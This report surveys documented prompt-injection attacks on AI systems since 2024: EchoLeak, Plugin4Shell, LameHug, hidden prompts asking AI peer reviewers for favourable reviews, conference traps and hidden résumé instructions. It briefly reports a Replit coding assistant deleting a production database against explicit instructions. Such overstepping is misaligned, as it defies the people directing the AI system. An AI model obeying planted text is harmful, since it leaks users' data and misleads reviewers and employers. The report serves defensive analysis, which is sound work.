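# Documented attacks on deployed AI assistants and coding agents since 2024

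## What counts as an attack in the wild, and how to weigh the evidence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing assistants. The attacker supplies text containing instructions, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or the company that runs it. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the chat window, and indirect if the text is in something the model reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. Since 2024 people outside the research community have planted such text in scientific papers, résumés, malware, software packages, issue trackers and web pages.

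News reports often use the same words for a flaw that researchers found in a test, an attempted attack that failed, and a theft with victims. To tell them apart, readers need some knowledge of how the systems work and of who could know what happened.

### Why a model can take reading for being told

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what should follow. That sequence includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any document that the software has fetched. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data. As a result, a sentence in a calendar invitation can influence the model as much as a sentence from the user.

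SQL injection exploited a similar weakness in databases. An attacker typed database commands into a web form, and programmers learned to stop this by checking that each input had the expected format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that this remedy does not carry over to language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check against. Developers can label outside text, tell the model to treat it only as information, and filter for suspicious phrasing. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not prevent them all.

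Many office assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a company's mail and files and add what they find to the model's input before it answers. An attacker then doesn't need an account on the assistant, only a way to get a document into a place it searches. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security company Aim Security, describes the flaw as agents handling trusted and untrusted material in the same "thought process", like a person who follows every instruction he reads.

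### What tools and permissions add

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse or send messages. A planted instruction can therefore make it take a wrong action, whereas a chatbot that obeys one gives a wrong answer, which its user may notice and ignore. A coding agent is an AI agent that works on software, in an editor, on the command line or in an automated build system. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, reports that they usually have tools for opening source files and for running commands in a terminal. The agents need these tools to do their job, but an intruder can use them too.

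How much damage a wrong action does depends on the agent's permissions, and an agent commonly has all the access of the employee who started it. The programmer Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some way of sending information out. Willison (2025) expects data theft whenever an agent has all three. Meta has turned this idea into a rule of thumb that an agent may have any two of the properties without supervision but needs a human's approval to combine all three.

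Most of the cases concern software development. Developers usually build programs using packages, which are bundles of other people's code. The main public registry for JavaScript packages is npm. A package may contain an install script, which runs automatically on the developer's machine when the package is installed. An attacker who tampers with a popular package can therefore reach many victims at once through a source they trust, which is called a supply-chain attack.

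A build workflow is an automated job, often run on GitHub Actions, that tests, labels or publishes a project's code. Some projects now run a coding agent inside a build workflow, where the agent reads bug reports written by strangers. Workflows and agents use access tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act with a person's or a project's permissions. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks to a second agent that should have had few permissions. An attacker can then delete a private project or make it public by sending a request to the second agent.

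Users can also extend an agent with skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives the agent new abilities. An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to outside tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Both come from third parties and add new text for the model to read.

### EchoLeak and Plugin4Shell: serious flaws, shown by researchers

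In a proof of concept, researchers show that an attack is possible, with no unwilling victim. In an attack in the wild, someone other than an authorised tester targets people or their systems without consent. EchoLeak is a proof of concept, though writers often describe it as an attack in the wild.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams that can search a user's mail and files. In January 2025 Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, it could retrieve the email, gather confidential material and put it in a web request that carried it to the attacker. The attack was labeled "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. Aim told Microsoft, which tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and finished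 fixing it on its own servers before Aim published its findings on 11 June.

Nothing on record indicates that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers. On 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" in the flaw's public record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces. More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still described EchoLeak as a controlled research chain with no known exploitation. These sources are less independent than they look, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft is best placed to search for signs of an attack, and the academic accounts repeat its statement. CISA made its entry three days after the flaw was published and gave no reasons.

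The wording used to describe EchoLeak has helped blur whether it was an attack in the wild. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but their own timeline notes the absence of exploitation in the wild. The exploit was "real-world" in the sense that it worked against a real product. The severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, rate what an attacker could do and don't show whether anyone did it. The basic method wasn't new either. Willison called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

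Plugin4Shell is a different kind of flaw, because attackers can exploit it without using text to manipulate a model. Coding agents install plugins, which bundle skills and other add-ons, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version so that its author cannot add harmful code after a review. On 17 September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR announced that four leading coding agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, which would run with the user's full access while the pin still appeared intact. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that by 21 September Anthropic had fixed Claude Code and OpenAI had fixed Codex. Microsoft had shipped no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google was retiring its Gemini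 CLI and did not plan to fix it.

The record of exploitation is thinner for Plugin4Shell than for EchoLeak. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no advisory from any of the four makers and no CVE number, the public identifier under which agencies file what they know about a software flaw. CISA therefore had no official entry in which to record exploitation as "none". The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are those vulnerable to the flaw, not those that were attacked. No official record settles whether anyone used Plugin4Shell against a victim.

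AIR's earlier work is a borderline case of an attack in the wild. The company says it built a malicious skill, watched it spread and took control of more than 26,000 agents. If the owners of those agents had not agreed to the test, it was more than a proof of concept, whatever the researchers intended.

### LameHug: the attacker's own AI

In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program that it named LameHug. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) says government bodies received the program in an archive attached to emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. LameHug sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model, which returned commands for collecting system details and office documents. The program then sent out what it had collected. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry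 in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, identifies the model as a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the program reached through the hosting platform Hugging Face.

LameHug's design depended on AI, but nobody subverted an AI system. The model answered a request from the program's operator. The victims were people with Windows computers, who would have been just as exposed if they had never used an AI product. LameHug therefore belongs under criminals' and spies' use of AI, along with phishing emails written by chatbots.

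CERT-UA linked the campaign with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a group that Russian intelligence controls. MITRE's entry attributes it to APT28 without that qualifier. *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* (Joyce, 2025) reports that in June Google's analysts saw APT28 using the same program, which they call PROMPTSTEAL. This gives some independent support for MITRE's firmer wording. Summaries of a case often drop such caveats, usually without a second source to support the stronger claim.

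Lists of "AI malware" mix the categories. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* groups LameHug, under Google's name for it, with QuietVault, which steals credentials and also uses AI tools it finds on the victim's machine, and FruitShell, which contains text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse malware. Only QuietVault and FruitShell involve someone else's AI. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* similarly discusses LameHug together with the tampered Amazon Q extension and the Nx attack, both of which tried to use victims' own AI tools.

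Ordinary break-ins to AI software can also be confused with attacks that manipulate a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had seen several groups exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to steal credentials and install malware. These attacks happened in the wild, but the flaw let outsiders run code without logging in, so they did not need to manipulate a model.

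### Planted, read, obeyed, harm done

This report sorts the evidence in the following cases into four stages: planted (someone placed an instruction), read (a deployed AI system took it in), obeyed (the system acted on it), and harm done (someone lost something). The stages were devised for these cases and are not an industry standard. Each stage needs its own evidence, because proof of an earlier stage is only weak evidence of a later one.

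Planting is the easiest to establish. A recovered file is enough, whether it is the package as the registry served it, the change in a project's public history, or an archived copy of the web page. Other people can examine the same file and check the finder's description. But a file cannot establish who made it or why. In August 2025, reports described PromptLock, a new ransomware program that used a language model to sort through files and write a personal ransom note. The sample was real, but it was not evidence of a criminal campaign, because it later proved to be part of an academic project, according to Wiz.

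Evidence that an AI system read the text is harder to find. Download counts and page views are not enough, since a person or an ordinary program may have fetched the file. A server log or session transcript showing the planted text in the model's input would establish it, but the company that runs the model usually holds these records. In 2025, another research demonstration, ShadowLeak, showed that a crafted email could lead ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, when connected to Gmail, to send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring might show nothing. A lack of user complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product built this way is safe.

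The best evidence for the third stage is a record of what the agent did, such as its command log, or a trace it left elsewhere, such as a posted comment or a changed file. The second best is an independent reconstruction, in which other researchers give the same text to the same product to show that the system could have obeyed. A later test may fail where the original attempt worked, or succeed where it failed, because models can respond differently to identical text from one run to the next, and makers change models and filters over time. Wiz saw this variability in the summer 2025 malware that used AI to generate code. The code differed with each run and seems to have failed in a number of cases, partly because of the models' safeguards.

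Harm may mean stolen data, lost money, deleted files or days of repair work. Victims' reports, a vendor's notice to customers, or the use of stolen credentials can establish it. Showing that the AI system was involved takes separate evidence. A poisoned package can steal passwords through ordinary code even if its instructions to an AI tool fail, in which case the prompt injection caused none of the damage.

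### Whose word it is

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. Their findings shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but some of their claims are easier to check than others. AIR's post on Plugin4Shell, for example, says that users of AIR's own marketplace and filter were unaffected. But OpenAI, which has no motive to exaggerate the flaw, supports AIR's technical finding, because its public list of changes for the repaired version of Codex includes verifying plugin versions. The outside evidence for Claude Code is weaker. Digital Matters found no mention of the flaw in the repaired release's nine notes, which leaves only AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed the fix. AIR is also the only source for its larger claims, about a "first" and about millions of agents. The evidence for Aim Security's claims is similarly mixed. Microsoft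 confirmed EchoLeak by repairing it, but Gruss had remedies to offer large companies when he said that every one he knew was "terrified" of deploying agents.

The maker of an attacked product has an interest in denying harm, but it usually has the better evidence. When Amazon said of its tampered Q extension that "no customer resources were impacted", the only other evidence Fortune could cite was Amazon's own security bulletin. Such a denial deserves some weight, because the maker can search logs that outsiders cannot, and because a false statement would hurt the company if it were exposed. It deserves more when the maker explains how it checked, or when an outsider can show why the attack could not have worked. A maker's admission of harm is stronger evidence than even a supported denial, because it goes against the company's interest.

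Attackers may claim success to gain notoriety or to pressure a victim to pay, and they may play down an operation that went wrong by calling it a warning or a joke. Their claims are weak evidence unless they include something others can check, such as a sample of the stolen records or a detail of the break-in that the victim later confirms.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are the most useful. Wiz, which sells cloud security and could have gained from presenting the AI malware of 2025 as a major advance, concluded that the attackers would have done better to write their code in advance, and guessed that they had used AI for the novelty. Google builds AI models and also sells intelligence about attackers, so it has reasons both to understate and to exaggerate the threat. Google said in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (February 2026)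 that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, meaning skilled and typically state-backed intruders. That statement covers only what Google could see, and it leaves out common criminals, lone hackers and job applicants who hide text in their résumés.

### What the catalogues count

Several organisations keep lists of AI security incidents, and the lists differ in size by orders of magnitude. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, has issued one for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they attach six named examples to the ten risks and write that "these are not theoretical risks". The six include EchoLeak, which has no known victim, and the tampered Amazon Q extension. They also include a 2025 incident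 in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, causing real damage without any attacker being involved.

OWASP's longer 2026 survey of agent security combines CVE records, vendor advisories and breach reports. It lists 57 security advisories for the automation platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. An advisory is a published notice that a flaw exists, so these counts don't measure successful attacks. A project can have many advisories because its code is poor, because many researchers examine it, or because its developers disclose problems conscientiously.

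*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is an online index with more than 7,000 entries, which it describes as publicly disclosed incidents. It maps each entry to OWASP's categories and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The table has a column for CVE numbers and a severity scale that goes down to "Info", which suggests that many entries record flaws and notices. If so, the total doesn't indicate how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving all kinds of AI, and most of that harm doesn't involve intruders.

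Vulnerability databases distinguish more carefully between flaws that have been demonstrated and flaws that have been exploited. GCVE lets contributors mark a flaw as seen, confirmed, exploited or not exploited, with a separate mark for a published proof of concept, which according to its notes does not by itself establish exploitation. However, such databases list flaws in products, so they omit a whole class of attempts in the wild. A hidden sentence in a résumé or a research paper does not exploit a bug in any particular product and will normally have no CVE number.

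The totals differ mainly because the lists count different things. EchoLeak counts as a flaw but has no known victims. A count of harmful failures would include the Replit deletion, which was not an attack. One list may count a poisoned package as a single incident, while another counts several thousand compromised machines.

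## Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers in research papers

Journals and conferences ask specialists to review papers before publication, and some of these reviewers now ask a chatbot for an assessment, often in breach of the rules. An author who expects this can hide a sentence in the paper telling the chatbot to review it favourably, which is an indirect prompt injection. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called this practice an obvious extension of the hidden text that job applicants put in résumés.

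The people who first publicly described hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers wanted to expose the trick. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea to a November 2024 Twitter post by Jonathan Lorraine and a paper that Rui Ye and colleagues released on 2 December 2024. By summer 2025, other researchers had used the trick in their own manuscripts.

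### The preprints of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 English-language preprints on arXiv, a public site where researchers post manuscripts that have not yet gone through formal peer review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white type on a white page or in type too small to see. A person looking at the page would miss them, but software that extracts the file's text would pick them up.

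Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, repeated the search a week later and found 18 papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorted the prompts into four types:

- Ten papers asked for a positive review, and two of these also told the model to leave out any negatives.
- Three told the model to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons.
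- Two combined those requests.
- Three contained a detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

Seven of the first ten papers used identical wording, so either they had authors in common or the text was passing from one group to another. The detailed outline shares a distinctive phrase with the demonstration by Ye and colleagues, and its users may have copied from that research, which warned about the problem.

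Readers can verify the hidden text that Lin and Nikkei reported. Lin lists every paper with its version number, and Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* includes a screen recording of a cursor revealing the white text in one of them. The number of papers is less certain because Lin searched for particular phrases and would have missed prompts worded differently.

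Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint sites and found nothing, and a search of Google Scholar turned up no published, peer-reviewed papers with such prompts. Lin suggested that the practice either had not yet spread or depended on the skills and culture of computer science. The prompts may also be easier to find on arXiv. Conferences take only the finished PDF, but arXiv, as Philosophy News points out, encourages authors to upload the source files for their papers, and the commands that turn text white are visible in those files.

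According to Lin, who draws on Nikkei's interviews, one author called the hidden prompt "inappropriate" and planned to withdraw the paper, and the author's university promised guidelines on AI. Another author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers". The news aggregator Particle.news reported in *Universities Withdraw Preprints and Probe Hidden AI Prompt Manipulation* that Stevens Institute of Technology and Dalhousie University ordered papers removed from circulation and opened investigations.

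ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, later classed hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that guidelines in South Korea had also banned such instructions.

### A prompt in a published article

By November 2026, hidden prompts had appeared on SSRN and inside a figure, two places where Lin had found none. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University who looks for errors and misconduct in papers, found one in a preprint on SSRN, which was among the four sites Lin had searched. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a tiny text box in the same colour as the graph around it. The prompt was subtler than most of the 2025 examples because it asked for a balanced review that came out favourable. The version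 that a journal later published does not contain the box, so it is unclear whether the journal's reviewers ever received a copy that did.

The other case was an article published in October 2026 in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reported that the article contained several such instructions. Taylor & Francis investigated and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026). *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, reported that the publisher said the authors had confirmed adding the prompt to a revised manuscript, in white one-point type in the data availability statement.

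### The claim that the prompts were traps

The "lazy reviewers" defence holds that a hidden prompt works only against reviewers who break the rules, since an honest reviewer never sees it. The grievance behind it is real, because many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI but authors have few ways to enforce the ban. Philosophy News describes an author who received a review that appeared to come from a language model. The reviewer recommended rejection and then stopped responding, while the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not bring in a replacement, and the author later hid a prompt in a paper.

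Lin replies that the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A real trap would contain something neutral or obviously wrong, such as an order to review a different paper. Some teachers set such traps by hiding an instruction in an essay assignment to mention an irrelevant word, which exposes any student who pasted the assignment into a chatbot. None of the 18 prompts worked that way. Lin adds that the defence lets an author get a good review if nobody notices the prompt and claim to have been testing reviewers if somebody does.

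A hidden request for praise also fails to detect AI-written reviews, because an author who gets a glowing review cannot tell whether a model followed the request or a human liked the paper. The author would have no reason to report the review in either case. Someone might still have hidden such a prompt out of anger at AI-written reviews rather than to gain an advantage, and the files cannot rule that out.

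### Conferences that set their own traps

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) built a trap to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. Its 2026 meeting received 24,661 papers and assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review but not to judge the work. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that violations could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own submissions.

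The organisers then hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, so the chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The design meets Lin's test for a trap because the instruction had no bearing on the verdict and the people checking the result had nothing to gain from a good review.

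*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own statement, reported that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without further review. These belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors required to review other papers in return for submitting their own. The test caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. An earlier wording of the statement mistakenly tied all 506 to the rejected papers. The organisers removed the offending reviews and dropped 51 reviewers entirely because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews.

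These figures come from the test's organisers, several of whom also co-wrote the most detailed later account, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The method makes false accusations unlikely. The organisers calculated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of even one false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The method is far more likely to miss reviewers who broke the ban. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and was easy to get around. They expected it to catch mainly reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into the form.

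NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, used hidden prompts for its December 2026 meeting that asked for telltale phrases in the review. Its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) nevertheless prohibits authors from attempting prompt injection. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the complaints that followed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for wider problems in peer review.

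Auer also said that he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found a prompt in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, he assumed that its authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision only after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about the scheme on Reddit. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this would not have helped an author whose reviewer never asked.

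The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention", so it is hard to judge how reliable their version is. Atito saw the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers and in the organisers' copy of her own. If the telltale phrases were also the same, the test was weaker than ICML's, because a human reviewer might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter gives as examples. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". He is hardly a neutral judge, but the complaints from a few reviewers do not disprove his claim.

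The conferences' traps also make it harder to know who hid an instruction in a paper. In 2025 such an instruction pointed to the paper's authors, but now the conference may have added it. The only way to find out is to compare the paper with the file the authors uploaded.

### How often an AI system reads the paper

A planted prompt can affect a review only if the reviewer gives that file to a language model. There is no public record of this happening with any of Lin's 18 papers, so the only evidence is general rates of AI use in reviewing.

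In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers barred from using language models admitted to using one anyway. Among those allowed limited use, 91.5% reported some use and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules forbade. The survey drew 1,486 responses from a much larger pool and excluded people whom the conference had already caught. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, the work by Rao and colleagues on which ICML based its trap, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 had AI assistance.

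Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It rated about 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the looser policy. Such programs often label a review as AI-written if a person wrote it and used a model to polish the prose, which does not require uploading the paper. A model therefore did not necessarily read the paper in the other 48% of cases under the ban.

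ICML's trap provides a lower but much firmer figure, because a model could include both phrases only if it had received the text of the PDF. The trap flagged 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban and 2.9% of about 34,000 under the looser policy, for which the organisers punished nobody. ICML's papers received nearly four reviews each, so at 1.5% per review, spread evenly, roughly one paper in eighteen would have had at least one reviewer who fed it to a model and passed on the output. If Lin's 18 papers were all submitted as posted, and their reviewers behaved like ICML's, about one of the papers would have had such a reviewer. The true number would probably be higher, given how much the trap missed.

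### Whether the model obeys

Two small tests of the prompts found on arXiv, both from the summer of 2025, gave little evidence that they worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of them to two papers and asked GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to review each paper five times. The model still listed weaknesses despite the instruction to leave them out. The test could show little about the prompt's effect on ratings, because the model had given the same papers averages of 8.3 and 8 without the added prompt. Lin also tested the prompts and found no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

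Larger experiments found effects ranging from slight to overwhelming:

- Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had a wide range of models produce 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Very simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway.
- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested an injected request for a positive review on 1,441 papers. The average rating rose by about 0.35 to 7.21, and the topics that the reviews raised as strengths and weaknesses barely changed.
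- Ye and colleagues, in the demonstration that preceded the Nikkei cases, raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, according to Lin.

Part of the disagreement comes from how favorably the models review papers without a hidden prompt. If a model already praises nearly everything, a 100% acceptance rate after injection can be a small change. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, best avoids this problem. It used four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and the others with a flaw in the methods, results or discussion. Three models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) reviewed them under either neutral instructions or strict ones that encouraged criticism, with 30 runs for each condition.

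According to Tomorrow's Publisher, hidden text raised the quality scores from all three models. In some conditions, the share of reviews recommending acceptance rose from none to nearly all. The strict instructions did not reliably prevent this, and the models became worse at finding flaws. This is the strongest evidence that a hidden prompt can reverse a verdict, but the test used a single base paper and small, inexpensive models that are now old.

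Evidence on newer models is less direct. Shortly before ICML's submission deadline in January 2026, the organisers tested their hidden instruction on the leading models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. Later, in each of the 795 flagged reviews, an AI tool chosen by a real reviewer followed hidden instructions in a paper, and the reviewer submitted the result.

However, the instruction was harmless, and a model that will insert a stock phrase may still ignore an instruction to change its judgement. The same caution applies to the 98.6% success rate that Lin cites as a sign of how effective these attacks can be. That figure comes from Rao and colleagues' research on detecting AI-written reviews, which counted a model as obeying if its review included a marker.

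### Whether a hidden prompt has got a paper accepted

No one has publicly traced a paper's acceptance to a hidden prompt. The Taylor & Francis article comes closest, since its authors admitted planting the prompt and the journal published the paper. But the authors added the prompt to a revised version, so reviewers had presumably already assessed an earlier version without it. The publisher retracted the article because the prompt broke its policies, not because it found that an AI system had read the prompt and recommended acceptance.

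One favourable review would also seldom decide the outcome. Each ICML paper had several reviewers, and a more senior researcher weighed their reports before recommending a decision. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the looser policy to the ban and found almost no difference in acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy. The experiment did not involve prompts asking for praise, and many reviewers ignored the rules, but it suggests that the extra AI use under the looser policy did not tilt decisions much.

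Even a successful hidden prompt would be hard to identify afterwards, because the reviewer has a reason to conceal the use of AI and a generous AI review may only reflect the leniency that Keuper measured. Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that superficially rewording the abstract, without changing the science, raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. NeurIPS calls this kind of tuning a "gray zone" and warns reviewers about it.

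The documented losses come from enforcement. Papers have been withdrawn or retracted over hidden prompts that may never have worked. ICML's 497 rejections penalized reviewers who broke the ban and also their co-authors, whether or not the co-authors had done anything wrong. Conferences could look for the missing evidence on whether the prompts worked, because they hold both the submitted PDFs and the reviews. The post on the Columbia blog urged NeurIPS and ICML to begin by scanning their submissions for hidden instructions.

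## Hidden text in résumés aimed at AI screening

Job applicants hid text in their résumés years before researchers hid prompts in papers, because employers already used software to sort applications. This software, called an applicant tracking system, stores the applications for a job and helps recruiters search and filter them. Early versions mostly matched keywords. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) describes applicants who responded by pasting the entire job description into their résumés in invisible white type.

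Employers added newer AI tools as applications increased. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn had risen more than 45% in a year, partly because applicants were using AI too. Half of companies already used AI in hiring, according to a survey cited by Fortune (2024). A year later, the New York Times, citing the World Economic Forum, reported that roughly 90% of employers used AI to filter or rank résumés (reprinted in The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, 2025). Neither figure for employers' AI use measures how many use a language model, since "AI" can also mean older matching software.

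### What the software reads

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how résumé-screening systems typically work. The software extracts the text from the résumé file, sorts it into fields such as skills, experience and education, and often compares keywords in those fields with the job's requirements. A language model may then score, rank or summarise the applicants. Some products instead give the model the whole text.

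As in research papers, hidden text reaches the model because a PDF stores words separately from their colour, size and position, and a program that extracts text may keep only the words. Barach (2026) adds in *ResumeShield* that a carelessly built system puts the applicant's text directly after the employer's instructions, with nothing to mark the boundary between them.

Applicants hide two kinds of text. Hidden keywords, job histories and copied job requirements add information about the applicant, which may be false. Hidden instructions tell the model how to rate the applicant. Zhang and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, but only the instructions are meant to make the model follow the applicant's commands. Keywords can also work on software that contains no language model, and Zhang and colleagues found them in résumés from 2019.

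### How common it is

The New York Times obtained figures from Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes about 300 million applications a year, and from ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States. Zhang and colleagues analysed résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research. Greenhouse also surveyed job seekers for its 2025 publication *An AI Trust Crisis*.

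| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, in The Star | Résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 | "A trick", not defined further | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Résumés it scans with AI | Hidden text | About 100,000 a year, or 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's matching product, July 2024 to November 2025 | Hidden keywords, experience and instructions | 993 (1.19%), of which 9.5% were instructions |
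| Zhang and colleagues | 113,405 résumés from employers' tracking systems, July 2019 to December 2025 | The same | 1,037 (0.91%), of which 4.3% were instructions |
| Greenhouse | 1,200 US job seekers | People who said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters | 41% |

Only the hireEZ study separates instructions from other hidden text. Its percentages imply that about 140 of the 196,682 résumés contained a hidden instruction, or roughly 1 in 1,400. In the more recent sample the rate was about 1 in 900.

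The study's detector looked for text that was tiny, close to the background colour or nearly invisible on the displayed page. A language model then judged whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. From manual checks, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases. They call their 1% total a conservative lower bound and report finding no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had cleared. However, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would make the true total several times higher. Correcting for false alarms would lower the estimate.

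In the longer series, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reports a sevenfold rise in the number of résumés with hidden text between July 2024 and November 2025. The rate in hireEZ's matching product fell over that period, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, so the increase came from the product processing more résumés. The announcement also describes the whole 1% as "concealed instructions", although more than nine in ten cases contained no instructions.

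ManpowerGroup's rate is ten times higher than the others. Its applicants may behave differently, or its software may count accidental hidden text, such as the watermark fragments and decorative lettering that caused false alarms in the hireEZ study. The New York Times did not report how the company checked its detections.

Greenhouse's survey result is about forty times its estimate from résumés. The two can differ because the survey counts anyone who tried the trick once, even if they sent most applications without it. Still, a gap that large suggests that many respondents counted ordinary keyword tailoring, or that Greenhouse's software misses many cases. In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught a hidden prompt. That is plausible even if only 1% of résumés contain one, because a manager may see hundreds of résumés.

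### Whether it changes a model's ranking

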